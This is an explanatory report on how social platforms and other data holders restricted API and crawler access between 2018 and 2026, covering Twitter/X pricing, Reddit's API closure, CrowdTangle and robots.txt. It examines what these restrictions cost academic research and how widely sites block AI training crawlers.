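# Data holders as gatekeepers over who can train and study large AI models

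## Data holders, platform interfaces and how access closed

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, images and other material, much of which people posted online. A data holder is whoever controls access to such a collection in practice, whether or not they wrote the material or own the copyright. Social platforms and newspaper publishers are data holders, and so are AI companies, which keep records of how people use their models. A data holder becomes a gatekeeper when others need its permission in practice to train or study a model. For much of the 2010s, the big social platforms gave that permission freely. Between 2018 and 2024, Facebook, Twitter and Reddit withdrew it or began charging for it. People have argued since about how much power this gives the platforms over AI developers and over anyone who wants to check what developers and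 platforms do.

### Interfaces, scraping and robots.txt

An application programming interface (API) is an official channel through which a program requests data from a service. The program sends a request, or "call", for data such as the newest comments in one Reddit forum, along with a key that identifies the program's developer. The service returns a structured record of each comment, with its text, username, time, score and the comment it replies to. The key lets the service count a developer's calls, cap them, charge for them or cut the developer off.

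Scraping is the automated copying of data from a website's pages without using its API. A scraper downloads a page as a browser would and extracts the text from the layout. It needs no key if the page is visible without an account, but it tends to break when the layout changes. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt listing the pages that automated visitors may fetch, but a scraper can ignore the file and still request other pages.

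The same posts are useful for very different purposes. A sociologist may want every public post about a vaccine from one month, with dates and usernames, to see who repeated a rumour and when. A developer of language models wants human writing in bulk because, as *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains, the models' performance depends on their size and the amount of training data. Both can send the same calls to the same API, so a researcher who collects millions of posts may look much like a small AI company. According to the same paper, platforms mostly built their APIs for businesses whose products would help the platform grow, and research was a side benefit, with the notable exception of Twitter's academic programme.

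### Who controls a Reddit comment

Suppose a plumber answers a question about a boiler on Reddit. The plumber is the author and probably the copyright owner, since Reddit's user agreement leaves ownership with the writer and gives Reddit only a licence to use the text. The author and the copyright owner can also be different. An employer may own what the plumber writes on the job, and a music publisher may own lyrics that another commenter pastes in. Reddit is the data holder because it runs the servers, issues the API keys and decides who may fetch comments in bulk. A data user is anyone who fetches the comment to use it, such as a public health researcher, an AI company or the maker of a phone app that displays Reddit threads.

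The phrase "Reddit's data" tends to blur these roles. Reddit can refuse a request for the comment without owning any copyright in it. The plumber can give a copy to anyone who asks, but cannot grant access to the rest of the thread or the site, which had more than 27 billion posts and comments in autumn 2026 (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). A comment can also have several data holders, because anyone who has copied it controls that copy. If the plumber deletes the comment on Reddit, those copies remain, a problem that came up in 2023.

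### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica, 2018

Until spring 2018, outside programs could collect activity on public Facebook pages, groups and events through the company's APIs. University researchers had built tools with these APIs, including the University of Amsterdam's widely used Netvizz. In March 2018, The Guardian published its investigation of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook data from a personality-test app built by the Cambridge psychologist Aleksandr Kogan. The app had gathered information from up to 87 million users.

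According to Bruns's *After the 'APIcalypse'*, Facebook then cut back its APIs for pages, groups and events on 4 April, with immediate effect. The same day, it closed the public API of Instagram, which it owned, almost four months earlier than announced. It also put existing apps through a new review, which Netvizz failed for reasons Facebook did not clarify.

Facebook's stated reason was to protect users' data, and it had nothing to do with AI training. Bruns suspects that the platforms also used the scandal as an excuse to shut out critical research. The evidence is circumstantial, and Bruns writes openly as an activist for data access. Still, awkwardly for Facebook, the company itself said that Kogan had obtained the data "in a legitimate way and through the proper channels" and broke the rules only by passing it on. The scandal concerned what an app could learn about the people who installed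 it and about their Facebook friends, who had never signed up and made up most of the 87 million. But the April cuts also restricted data about activity on public pages.

Twitter tightened its rules that year too. It made developers describe their intended use before it issued API keys, and it stopped third-party apps from refreshing timelines automatically or sending push notifications. It also declined to renew the licence of Texifter, the only commercial data service specifically for academics.

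### Twitter, from free access to pay-per-use

Twitter, which was renamed X in July 2023, then widened access for a while. According to X's *Changelog*, Twitter opened an Academic Research track in January 2021 that let approved researchers search the full archive of posts and retrieve up to 10 million a month. That November, it added free access levels for other developers and removed the terms that had restricted them from replicating Twitter's own features.

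Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In January 2023 the company cut off third-party apps such as Tweetbot and Twitterrific and changed its terms to ban substitutes for its own app. In February it decided to end free API access, and in March it launched paid tiers, as The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) recounts. Public transit agencies and emergency responders lost access along with academics. Musk said the charges were needed to end automated spam, according to Fortune (2023). That is a better reason to charge programs that write posts than programs that only read them, since downloading old posts doesn't create spam.

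| Terms | Posts a program could read per month | Price per month | Price per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard track, 2021 | 500,000 | free | none |
| Academic track, 2021 | 10 million | free | none |
| Lowest paid tier, 2023 | 10,000 | $100 | $10 |
| Middle paid tier, 2023 | 1 million | $5,000 | $5 |
| Pay-per-use, 2026 | up to 3 million | by volume | $5 |

A research group that had collected 10 million posts a month for free could now get only 1 million for $5,000 a month. To keep collecting 10 million, it would have needed the enterprise plan. BNN Bloomberg reported that this plan started at $42,000 a month and covered less than 1% of tweets.

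X dropped the flat tiers for most users in February 2026. It kept free access only for what it calls public utility apps, according to *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (Roboin, 2026). In July 2026 X listed a price of $0.005 for each post read, so a million posts still cost $5,000. The change helped small users but not large ones. Reading 10,000 posts now costs $50, while the entry plan had risen to $200 a month before X replaced it. By late November X capped pay-per-use at 3 million post reads a month, which would cost $15,000 at the July price, and required an enterprise contract for anything more. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) points out that businesses that have outgrown a prototype or a small app need that contract anyway. Buyers can get up to 20% of their spending back as credit for models from xAI,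 Musk's AI company.

### Reddit, Pushshift and the third-party apps

Before 2023, a program that identified itself to Reddit could make up to 60 requests a minute, according to a researchers' guide from Mississippi State University (2022). People who wanted Reddit's past posts and comments in bulk usually got them from Pushshift, an independent archive.

On 18 April 2023, Reddit announced a paid "premium access point" for companies, among other changes. Engadget's *Reddit will charge companies for API access, citing AI training concerns* tied the plan directly to firms such as Google and OpenAI, which had used Reddit's conversations to build their models. When the prices came out, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave a broader reason. He wrote that Reddit had to be a self-sustaining business and could "no longer subsidize commercial entities that require large-scale data use". According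 to TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained*, access remained free for identified programs that made fewer than 100 queries a minute, which Huffman said covered 90% of apps. Above that, Reddit charged $0.24 per 1,000 calls.

At Reddit's price of $0.24 per thousand calls, 50 million calls cost $12,000, which *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) treats as the yearly cost of research at typical volumes. That looks too high for a researcher who can spread the calls evenly over a year. At about 95 calls a minute, all of the work could fit within the free limit, provided Reddit accepted the use as non-commercial. The charge fell mainly on programs that served many people at once. The paper also lists Reddit's earlier access as unlimited, but it was capped at 60 requests a minute.

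The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, put its bill at $20 million a year, in a post that Tsai quotes at length. Reddit's rate was $12,000 for 50 million API calls, so that bill implies about 83 billion calls a year. The developer reported paying Imgur, an image-sharing site, $166 for 50 million calls. A Reddit spokesman told BNN Bloomberg that the company needed to be "fairly paid" for supporting high-usage apps and that its prices reflected usage levels comparable to its own costs. TechTarget notes that Reddit also had another interest, because users who moved to the official app would see more of its advertisements and the company was preparing to list its shares.

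Nearly 9,000 Reddit forums went dark in protest that June. Their volunteer moderators often relied on outside apps to remove spam, and some users relied on those apps for accessibility features that the official app lacked. Huffman told reporters that Reddit had made "a business decision that we're not negotiating on" (Fortune, 2023). Apollo, rif is fun, Sync and BaconReader all closed on 30 June 2023, the day before the charges began.

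Reddit had cut off Pushshift's access earlier, soon after the April announcement. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's open letter, *Restricting Reddit Data Access Threatens Online Safety & Public-Interest Research*, described Pushshift as a resource for online communities, journalists and thousands of academics. Reagle's *On TheoryOfReddit* explains that one reason given for the cutoff was privacy, because Pushshift kept comments after their authors had deleted them from Reddit and was slow to act on removal requests. This objection has some force, since people who delete comments have a real interest in making them disappear, and others did use Pushshift to look up deleted messages. According to Fast Company Middle East, Reddit eventually agreed to let moderators apply for access.

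Reddit went much further on 30 September 2026, when it announced that it would end public access to its Data API. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) gives the timetable. Reddit stopped taking new access requests on 31 October, will begin removing unregistered programs on 12 January 2027, and will close public access for the rest in March. Only partners with written agreements are exempt. Other developers can try to move their programs to Devvit, a platform that Reddit runs. More than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to do so by the time of the announcement, according to *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026).

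For the remaining months, approved non-commercial programs have free access, up to 100 queries a minute. Commercial users need a contract, but Reddit doesn't publish contract prices, and the $0.24 rate from 2023 is the last it announced. These details come from *Reddit API Pricing 2026* (2026), a guide by Data365, a vendor with an interest in the market.

Reddit also ended its RSS feeds on 13 November 2026. RSS is a format that lets a program check a page for new items without logging in, and Reddit said it had become "a common surface for large-scale scraping and automated abuse". In late October Huffman announced that the site would become mainly for logged-in users. Fischer reports that the company explained the change by saying most unauthorised scraping takes place on pages anyone can open without an account.

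### Meta and CrowdTangle, 2024

According to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024), CrowdTangle began in 2011 as an independent monitoring tool that its founders offered to publishers such as BuzzFeed and CNN. Facebook, the company now called Meta, later bought it. After the cuts of 2018, it became the main way to study public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Users could search those posts, follow them in real time and see how a page or group had grown. Its coverage was always incomplete and, as Mimizuka and colleagues note, favoured pages and groups with more than 25,000 followers. They also note that the company could deny anyone an account.

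Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024 and offered the Meta Content Library in its place. Applicants must belong to an academic or non-profit institution and pursue scientific or public interest research, and a data archive at the University of Michigan reviews their applications. Commercial newsrooms could not apply in their own right. In its FAQ, Meta referred CrowdTangle users to its business dashboards and to outside vendors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) called the replacement virtually useless to journalists because of the rules on its use. The Bureau had relied on CrowdTangle to investigate pandemic misinformation.

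Meta's stated reason in the FAQ was that it wanted to concentrate its resources on new research tools, which it had designed to meet new legal requirements on data sharing and its own privacy and security standards. The FAQ does not mention AI training.

### Which closures the companies tied to AI

Among the closures of 2018 to 2024, only Reddit's charges had AI training as a stated reason, and Huffman soon made it part of a wider complaint about commercial users. A company's stated reason may not be its main one. Mimizuka and colleagues argue that the rise of language models contributed to the later restrictions by making user-generated text more valuable and platforms more careful about giving it away. That is plausible for 2023, when platforms could see how AI developers were using their text.

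Burnat and Davidson pair each restriction since 2018 with an AI product that the same platform launched at about the same time. They infer the connection, and some of the pairings are weak. Platforms release AI features so often that almost any restriction will fall within six months of one. Their table also gives a lag of under three months between Twitter ending free access and the launch of Grok, xAI's chatbot, but xAI released Grok in November 2023, nine months after Twitter's February decision.

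Reddit's 2026 measures are a clearer case, because the company named scraping as a reason when it announced them. It had also been licensing its content to Google and OpenAI since 2024, so it had paying customers to protect. But Huffman gave Fischer two other reasons for the move to logged-in use: a better experience for users and a stronger advertising business. Advertising brings in almost 95% of Reddit's revenue.

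## What researchers lost

When a platform closes an API, researchers may publish less, have fewer platforms to choose from, find it harder to repeat one another's work, or depend more on the company they are studying. Most of the evidence concerns Twitter because most of the research used Twitter data. *How I Stopped Worrying about the Twitter Archive* (2016) attributed Twitter's dominance to its convenient API rather than its popularity or the quality of its data. The data later improved, and by 2022 Twitter's academic track returned almost every tweet that matched a search, according to tests in *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022).

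### Fewer studies of Twitter

In *RIP Twitter API* (2024), Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues tried to count all the studies that had used Twitter data. They searched eight academic databases for records that mentioned Twitter together with "data", "API" or "dataset". They checked at least 50 results from each database by hand and judged 80% to 97% of them relevant, so the total probably includes a few thousand irrelevant studies. It also misses some relevant ones, because the team searched only titles, abstracts and keywords.

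The updated version of *RIP Twitter API* lists 33,306 studies from 2006 to 2024. The number published each year grew by a median of 25% until 2022, rose by only 0.6% in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024.

The original version reported a 13% fall for 2023, which disappeared in the later count. The team had made the first count on 12 December 2023, before the year was over and probably before the databases had listed many of that year's papers. The fall reported for 2024 could also shrink if the team counted early, so the end of growth is better established than the size of the fall.

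Publication lag may hide part of the loss. A study published in 2024 may use tweets its authors downloaded in 2022, so it counts as Twitter research even if nobody could afford to start it today. Murtfeldt and colleagues expected further declines for this reason. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of work on spotting automated accounts, similarly notes that the closure probably did not affect most of the studies it covers, because they date from 2024 or earlier.

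Output in 2024 was about 12% below its 2022 level. If it had kept growing by 25% a year, it would have been 56% above that level, so 44% of the projected studies are missing. That projection is too high, because no field grows by 25% a year indefinitely and pandemic research had probably inflated the totals just before the closure.

The count also doesn't isolate the effect of ending free access from the effects of other changes at Twitter. *The Vibes Are Off* (Bisbee and Munger, 2024) notes that Musk's takeover also changed the company's approach to misinformation and the site's features. Some researchers no longer wanted to work on X. One American information scientist told Mimizuka and colleagues that it would be wrong to support the platform's business in any way. Money may have mattered too, since *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025* (Coalition for Independent Technology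 Research, 2025) describes shrinking funding for the whole field.

A better test would compare Twitter with platforms whose access did not change. Smith, Gould and Manley (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics*, come closest to doing this. They found 1,409 studies of cities that used social media data, about 500 of which drew on Twitter. Publication of these studies overall began to slow in 2021, and the number using Twitter started to decline even earlier, then fell more sharply from 2022. Free access ended only in 2023, so its loss may have sped up the decline but can't have started it. Smith and colleagues call the reasons unclear.

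### Projects that stopped or shrank

Surveying researchers directly avoids the publication lag. In September 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at the request of Reuters, whose reporter Sheila Dang published the results that November. Respondents had cancelled 30 projects, stalled on 47 and moved 27 to other platforms. Another 47 were continuing, though some of those researchers expected trouble collecting new data. Most respondents blamed the API changes for the projects they had cancelled or paused.

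The Coalition had sent the survey to its own members and to several academic mailing lists. People who had lost a project had more reason to answer, and the Coalition was campaigning against the change. Its earlier open letter, which Nieman Lab covered, had warned that the new terms would break more than 300 projects. The survey is good evidence that at least 104 projects suffered, but it doesn't show what share of all Twitter research did. *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024) cites a conference talk about the survey for a figure of about 60%, which applies only to the people who replied.

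One of the stalled projects studied child safety on X. Researchers also lost Botometer, an Indiana University tool that detected automated accounts and that Musk had cited when arguing about bots. Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, described the tool as effectively defunct in a Columbia Journalism Review interview, *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023).

Other projects continued in a weaker form. *Wellness Influencer Responses to COVID-19 Vaccines on Social Media* was designed to find influencers by mapping who followed whom. After free access ended, the study had only a random 10% sample of tweets, which contained no follower lists. It mapped retweets instead, which could miss people whose posts many users read but few retweet.

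Halfway through its data collection, *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) lost its free access and the data field that showed which application had posted a tweet, which it had been using to identify adverts. In Brazil, *The Interfaces Twitter Elections Dataset* had to stop on 24 July 2023, before it had finished collecting reposts from the 2022 presidential election. The old API's limits had already made it impossible to collect the tweets of Jair Bolsonaro's 8.6 million followers. Both teams still published, so counting papers would not reveal these losses.

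### Asking for permission

After the closures, researchers who wanted official access usually had to apply to each platform. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Mimizuka and colleagues studied how that worked in practice. They collected 180 survey responses through seven professional organisations and four research networks. They also interviewed 19 researchers between October 2024 and February 2025, 12 of whom worked in the EU.

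| Data programme | Applied | Accepted | Denied | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 31 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| TikTok | 21 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta Content Library | 19 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| YouTube | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

About half of these applicants were still waiting for a decision when they answered the survey. The numbers are small, and Mimizuka and colleagues recruited people with an interest in platform data, so the table can't give a general acceptance rate. It also shows only where applications stood at the time of the survey. Some researchers got access later, and several interviewees had used TikTok's API.

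Some of the reasons for the frustration came up in interviews. X told one European computer scientist that a project on hate speech fell outside the scope of the DSA, and offered no way to contest the decision. TikTok turned down a researcher at a publicly funded institute because the institute wasn't a university. An American researcher didn't learn that Reddit had rejected an application until a Reddit employee mentioned at a workshop that the decisions were out.

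Burnat and Davidson compared X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta from 2018 to 2024, using the companies' terms, API documentation and transparency reports, as well as published research and press coverage. They rated each company against eight provisions of the DSA's article on data access, then did the same for all 19 services they counted as covered by the law. Two researchers coded the wider set separately and agreed 78% of the time.

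Burnat and Davidson converted the ratings into numbers, from 100 for full compliance down to −25 for a policy that contradicts the law, and the eight social media services averaged 32%. That average is unreliable because the number attached to each rating is arbitrary, and because documents show only what a company offers on paper, which can be quite different from what an applicant gets. Burnat and Davidson also acknowledge that the DSA's rules for the largest platforms didn't apply to Reddit.

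By their account, none of the four companies let outside researchers see how much its algorithms had boosted a post, or which posts its moderators had removed and why. Researchers also couldn't follow a coordinated campaign from one platform to another. Some of these gaps existed before the closures. TikTok, for example, had no earlier research API to close.

### What approved researchers can retrieve

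Researchers who do get access may still see less than an ordinary user. To measure the gap, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, used software to run one Instagram account and one TikTok account, scrolling and liking posts as a person might. The Instagram account browsed from July to November 2024, around the US election, and the TikTok account in January and February 2025, around the German election. The software saved more than 4,000 posts as they appeared, with all the data the browser received. Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer looked for the same posts in the Meta Content Library and TikTok's Research API.

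Researchers could retrieve about half of the Instagram posts and three quarters of the TikTok posts. The Instagram figure is out of date. For much of the study period, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, a rule that alone would exclude 49% of the posts in the sample. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The current rule would exclude only 2.5%.

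The missing quarter of TikTok videos may have little to do with the API. Bekavac and Mayer also checked whether the videos were still on the site, and about 23% were gone by 4 March 2025. Deletions by users and moderators, or accounts turning private, could therefore explain nearly all of the gap.

The disappearance of videos is still a serious problem for research on elections. Political videos made up a tenth of the feed, and only 54% of them stayed online, compared with 79% of the other videos. Some of the missing videos had more than a million views. TikTok can take up to 48 hours to add a new video to its research API, so a video that disappears sooner may never be added. TikTok's and Meta's research APIs both leave out livestreams, and Meta's also leaves out Instagram's short-lived Stories.

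Approved researchers also get fewer details about each post than a browser does. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 data fields and the Meta Content Library's API returned 100. For TikTok, Bekavac and Mayer cite another team's 2023 count, which found 186 fields in the data sent to a browser and 32 in the research API. Many of the missing fields may be useless for research, but some have names that suggest fact-checks, limits on sharing or the detection of AI-generated images. These would help researchers see what Instagram had done to a post.

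Request limits then restrict how much researchers can collect. Meta allows 1,000 queries and 500,000 records a week, with a separate cap of 500,000 comments. TikTok allows 1,000 requests and 100,000 records a day. That is roughly 2 million records a month from Meta and 3 million from TikTok, compared with the 10 million tweets a month Twitter's academic track used to provide. A few popular posts can use up Meta's comment allowance, since each of the ten most discussed posts in the sample had at least 240,000 comments. The limits affect large teams most. One laboratory head told Mimizuka and colleagues that all the lab's researchers shared one quota, so only one project could use the API at a time.

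Meta makes researchers analyse API data in a secure computing environment instead of downloading it. This is a remote system where they run their code on the data and can take out only results that have passed a review. The rules often also require prior approval for the code and block many software packages by default. One European researcher who had tried Meta's system called it "barely usable".

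Both companies also restrict linking their data with information from elsewhere. Meta forbids it without written approval, and TikTok bans it at the level of individual users or devices. These rules would stop a political scientist from connecting people's survey answers with their posts, or from finding out whether the same person runs accounts on two platforms. They also make it harder to check the research APIs themselves, which requires comparing them with a second source. Bekavac and Mayer concede that their own study may conflict with the companies' terms.

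Their percentages come from one account on each platform, both set up as an adult man in Switzerland interested in politics. Another user's feed might give quite different results. The quotas and linking rules, by contrast, apply to every approved researcher.

### Repeating earlier work

Scientists check a finding by running the analysis again on the same data. Researchers studying Twitter often could not publish the tweets they used, so they shared lists of tweet identification numbers, and anyone with API access could fetch the tweets. At X's price in July 2026, fetching 10 million tweets would cost $50,000. Researchers now also need permission each time they share such a list, according to Murtfeldt and colleagues.

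Even with free access, the second team would have retrieved a different dataset, because users delete tweets and the company suspends accounts. *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* (Küpfer, 2024) shows that this loss isn't random and considerably affects studies of emotionally charged or controversial topics. In a study of hate speech, for example, the worst posts are the most likely to have disappeared, so a second team would tend to find less hate speech than the original researchers did.

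Research using Twitter data was also hard to reproduce long before Musk bought the company and access closed. *The Story of Goldilocks and Three Twitter's APIs* (Kim, Nordgren and Emery, 2020) found that few studies described their data collection in enough detail for anyone to repeat it.

Under the newer research programmes, datasets shrink while researchers are still working on them. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that is no longer available. Meta sends out lists of posts to delete and makes researchers certify that they have done so. Query results can also change for no apparent reason. One researcher asked TikTok's API for all of a politician's videos from a single month and got ten, then ran the same query again and got nine, although the politician's profile showed twelve.

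### Independence from the company

When access to Twitter's API was free, a researcher with a key could choose a new question and start collecting tweets the same day. Researchers were never fully independent, because Twitter could change the API at any time. Under the newer programmes, researchers usually have to describe each project before they see any data, and the company they want to study often decides whether the project qualifies.

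Mimizuka and colleagues call this arrangement "independence by permission," a phrase from Wagner's analysis of Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election. Companies may also want to see results early. TikTok's terms, for instance, require researchers to share publications in advance. This could make researchers who need continued access more cautious, though it doesn't prove that TikTok suppresses anything.

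Researchers who rely on a company's data also have to trust that the company prepared it properly. Social Science One, a programme that gave academics access to Facebook data, distributed a dataset that turned out to be missing half its contents because of production errors. Researchers could have spotted the gap much more easily if they had been able to check the dataset against data from an outside source.

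Fear of lawsuits also constrained researchers. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical reports about it. That September, 104 of the Coalition's 167 respondents named possible legal action as a concern, Dang reported. Bruns's notes on the later talk say that over half had cancelled projects out of fear of being sued, but the figures Dang reported show only that they were concerned about legal action.

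### Moving to other platforms and methods

Some researchers see an upside in losing easy access to Twitter data, because it might push them towards platforms they had neglected. One European academic told Mimizuka and colleagues that scholars had long treated Twitter as a stand-in for the whole internet because its data was easy to get. Twitter was a poor stand-in. *Ethical and Methodological Considerations of Twitter Data for Public Health Research*, a systematic review, found that most of the studies it covered focused on users in the United States.

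Some researchers appear to be making such a shift. In the 2023 survey, those who planned to leave Twitter most often chose Reddit, followed by TikTok and YouTube. In urban research, Smith and colleagues found that the Chinese platform Weibo and a mixed group of smaller sources were gaining share as Twitter lost it. But Lukito told CJR that the researchers leaving Twitter were mostly moving to other platforms with some form of API. They were still relying on convenient sources, and some will soon have to move again because Reddit is closing public access to its API in March 2027.

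Whether switching platforms works depends on the research question. Researchers studying how people talk about depression can learn a lot from Reddit, perhaps more than from Twitter, but those studying whether hate speech rose on X after the takeover need data from X. The diversification argument is reasonable for research that uses a platform to study society, but it fails for research on the platform itself, which companies have the most reason to discourage.

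Data donation is the most promising of the newer methods. Researchers ask volunteers to share a copy of their social media data and often to answer a survey as well. The volunteers know what they are sharing and can refuse. The data may include private activity that no public API offered, and researchers can link it to survey answers, which is difficult under Meta's and TikTok's rules. For questions such as whether people who see more political videos become more likely to vote, donated data could be better than anything Twitter used to provide.

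Data donation is a poor way to study how something spreads across a whole platform. Suppose 10,000 accounts out of 10 million share a rumour. A random panel of 2,000 donors would include about two of them, far too few to trace where the rumour started. Donors also aren't a random sample, since people who distrust researchers or have something to hide are less likely to take part. Recruiting and paying donors costs money, and Bekavac and Mayer note that posts may have vanished by the time volunteers hand over their data.

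Scraping can reach more posts, but it is unreliable and bad at recovering old ones. Some researchers who spoke to Mimizuka and colleagues avoided it for those reasons, and others worried about its ethics or about breaking a site's terms. Commercial vendors also sell social media data, though one interviewee complained that they collect it less systematically than an API would. Researchers can also check small samples by hand. One who had done this on TikTok valued the close reading it allowed, but still wanted an API to study the platform at scale.

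### The privacy case for restriction

*To scrape or not to scrape, this is dilemma* acknowledges that before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, researchers made extensive use of Facebook data, sometimes with little regard for privacy rules. Most of the people who wrote the posts had never heard of the studies.

Several of the current restrictions are reasonable protections for users. Limits on linking pseudonymous accounts to other records make it harder to find out who runs them. Secure environments make it harder for a careless team to leak a database, and deletion rules protect people who have changed their minds about a post. The follower threshold also has some justification, because a person with 80 followers may not expect a university to archive their posts. But in Bekavac and Mayer's study, Instagram had recommended posts from accounts that small to a stranger.

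Burnat and Davidson argue that privacy is mostly an excuse. They say that all four companies give commercial partners more data than they give researchers, and that universities can sign contracts and pass security audits just as businesses can. This is a fair objection to X, which sells posts to developers who can pay for them, but it is weaker as a general claim about motives. They rate commercial access as "extensive" at every company from documents, without measuring what the partners receive, and a company could care about privacy and still make exceptions for money.

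The restrictions also don't closely match how sensitive the data is. A politician's public videos carry little privacy risk, yet a researcher needs TikTok's approval to collect them through its API. A researcher at a European civil society group told Mimizuka and colleagues that LinkedIn had asked about 40 questions before it would consider a request. The researcher called LinkedIn's security demands disproportionate for public data.

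Privacy is a good reason to protect private messages, deleted posts and the identities of ordinary users, but a much weaker reason to let the company under study choose the researchers. The US Census Bureau already lets outside researchers analyse confidential records at 37 secure sites, and Burnat and Davidson propose a European version for platform data. If a public body ran it, researchers could work with sensitive data without the platform's approval of their questions. The platform would still have to supply the data, and someone would have to check that it was complete.

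## Exclusion by technical means

Closing an API does not stop scraping, so a data holder that wants to keep AI developers out needs further barriers. Exclusion means keeping a particular user or use away from data, and it is a matter of degree. Most barriers on a public website make copying slower, more expensive or easier to detect, but few make it impossible.

The weakest tool is a robots.txt file, which works only on crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) whose operators choose to obey it. A rate limit is stronger because it caps how many pages one visitor can fetch in a given time. At one page a second, a sociologist could copy 10,000 pages in under three hours, but a developer would need almost 32 years to copy a billion. A login wall shows pages only to people with accounts, so the site's owner can see who is reading and close accounts that are used to fetch too many pages.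 It also turns away casual readers and any search engine the owner hasn't exempted.

The strongest common tool is a block by a network provider such as Cloudflare or Akamai, whose servers sit between a website and its visitors. Because the provider sees traffic to very many sites, it can recognise a crawler that a single site might miss and refuse its requests before they reach the site. Human readers and search engines can still get through.

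### What robots.txt can and cannot express

Website owners have used robots.txt since 1994, according to Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*. A newspaper that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but stay out of OpenAI's training data could publish this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /admin/
```

GPTBot is the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, and "Disallow: /" covers every page on the site. OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search feature. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file doesn't name, and the rule below it covers only the administration pages. If another company launched a training crawler under a new name, it would be allowed to fetch every article until the newspaper added that name to the file.

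AI companies decide which purposes a website can tell apart, because nothing in the file mentions training or search. The newspaper can separate the two only because OpenAI runs a different crawler for each and publishes their names. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement at Google. A site can list the name Google-Extended to refuse some uses of its pages in Google's generative models, but this doesn't change what Google's search crawler, Googlebot, collects.

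Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes a free archive of web pages that it collects with a crawler called CCBot. Universities and AI companies download the same archive, so a site can't use robots.txt to allow CCBot for research but block it for commercial training.

Website owners also make mistakes when naming crawlers in robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.5% of websites disallowed one of two supposed Anthropic crawlers that the company said were not its own, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot. Even a correct file is only a request, since the technical standard for robots.txt, quoted by Mehri and colleagues, says that its rules "are not a form of access authorization".

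### How many sites restrict AI crawlers

*Consent in Crisis*, a study by volunteer AI researchers in the Data Provenance Initiative, recorded the first big wave of restrictions. The researchers sampled 14,000 web domains from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of training text derived from Common Crawl. The sample included almost 4,000 domains that had supplied the most text. They then used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old versions of web pages, to track each domain's robots.txt file from January 2016 to April 2024.

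Longpre and colleagues measured restrictions in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so sites with more text count for more. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens came from domains that completely barred at least one of the crawlers in the study. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the collection. The increase came directly after OpenAI and Google introduced the names GPTBot and Google-Extended, which site owners could then block. The share rose most among news sites, from 3% of their tokens to nearly 45%.

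These figures show how much of the material a crawler that obeys websites' restrictions could no longer collect from the original sites. Developers can still download C4 itself, which comes from pages that Common Crawl collected in April 2019.

They also count a domain as restricted even if it shut out only one organisation, usually OpenAI. In the largest C4 sources, OpenAI's crawlers were completely banned from 25.9% of tokens, compared with 13.3% each for Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. At least 12.6% of the tokens were therefore on domains that barred OpenAI but not Common Crawl, whose archive anyone, including OpenAI, could download.

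More recent counts cover different groups of sites. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (Andrews) reports a 2026 survey by Zyte, a company that sells scraping services, of 11,100 popular landing pages. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) gives a figure for Cloudflare's customers. On 7 October 2026, Mehri and colleagues read 569 robots.txt settings from a random sample of websites of young software and finance companies.

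| Sample | Date | Restriction counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three training collections (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | Complete ban on at least one crawler studied | 5–7% of tokens |
| Largest sources in those collections | April 2024 | Same | 20–33% of tokens |
| Popular landing pages (Andrews) | 2026 | Rule against a named AI crawler | 12.7% of sites |
| Cloudflare's customers (Rijo) | September 2026 | Block on AI training | 17% of sites |
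| Startup websites (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | Block on at least one training crawler | 3.2% of sites |

The lower figures for 2026 don't show that restrictions have eased, because they count every site equally, while the 2024 figures give more weight to sites with more text. Much of the variation depends on a site's purpose. In Zyte's survey, 64% of newspapers named an AI crawler to block, while startups have less reason to block crawlers because they want people to find their websites.

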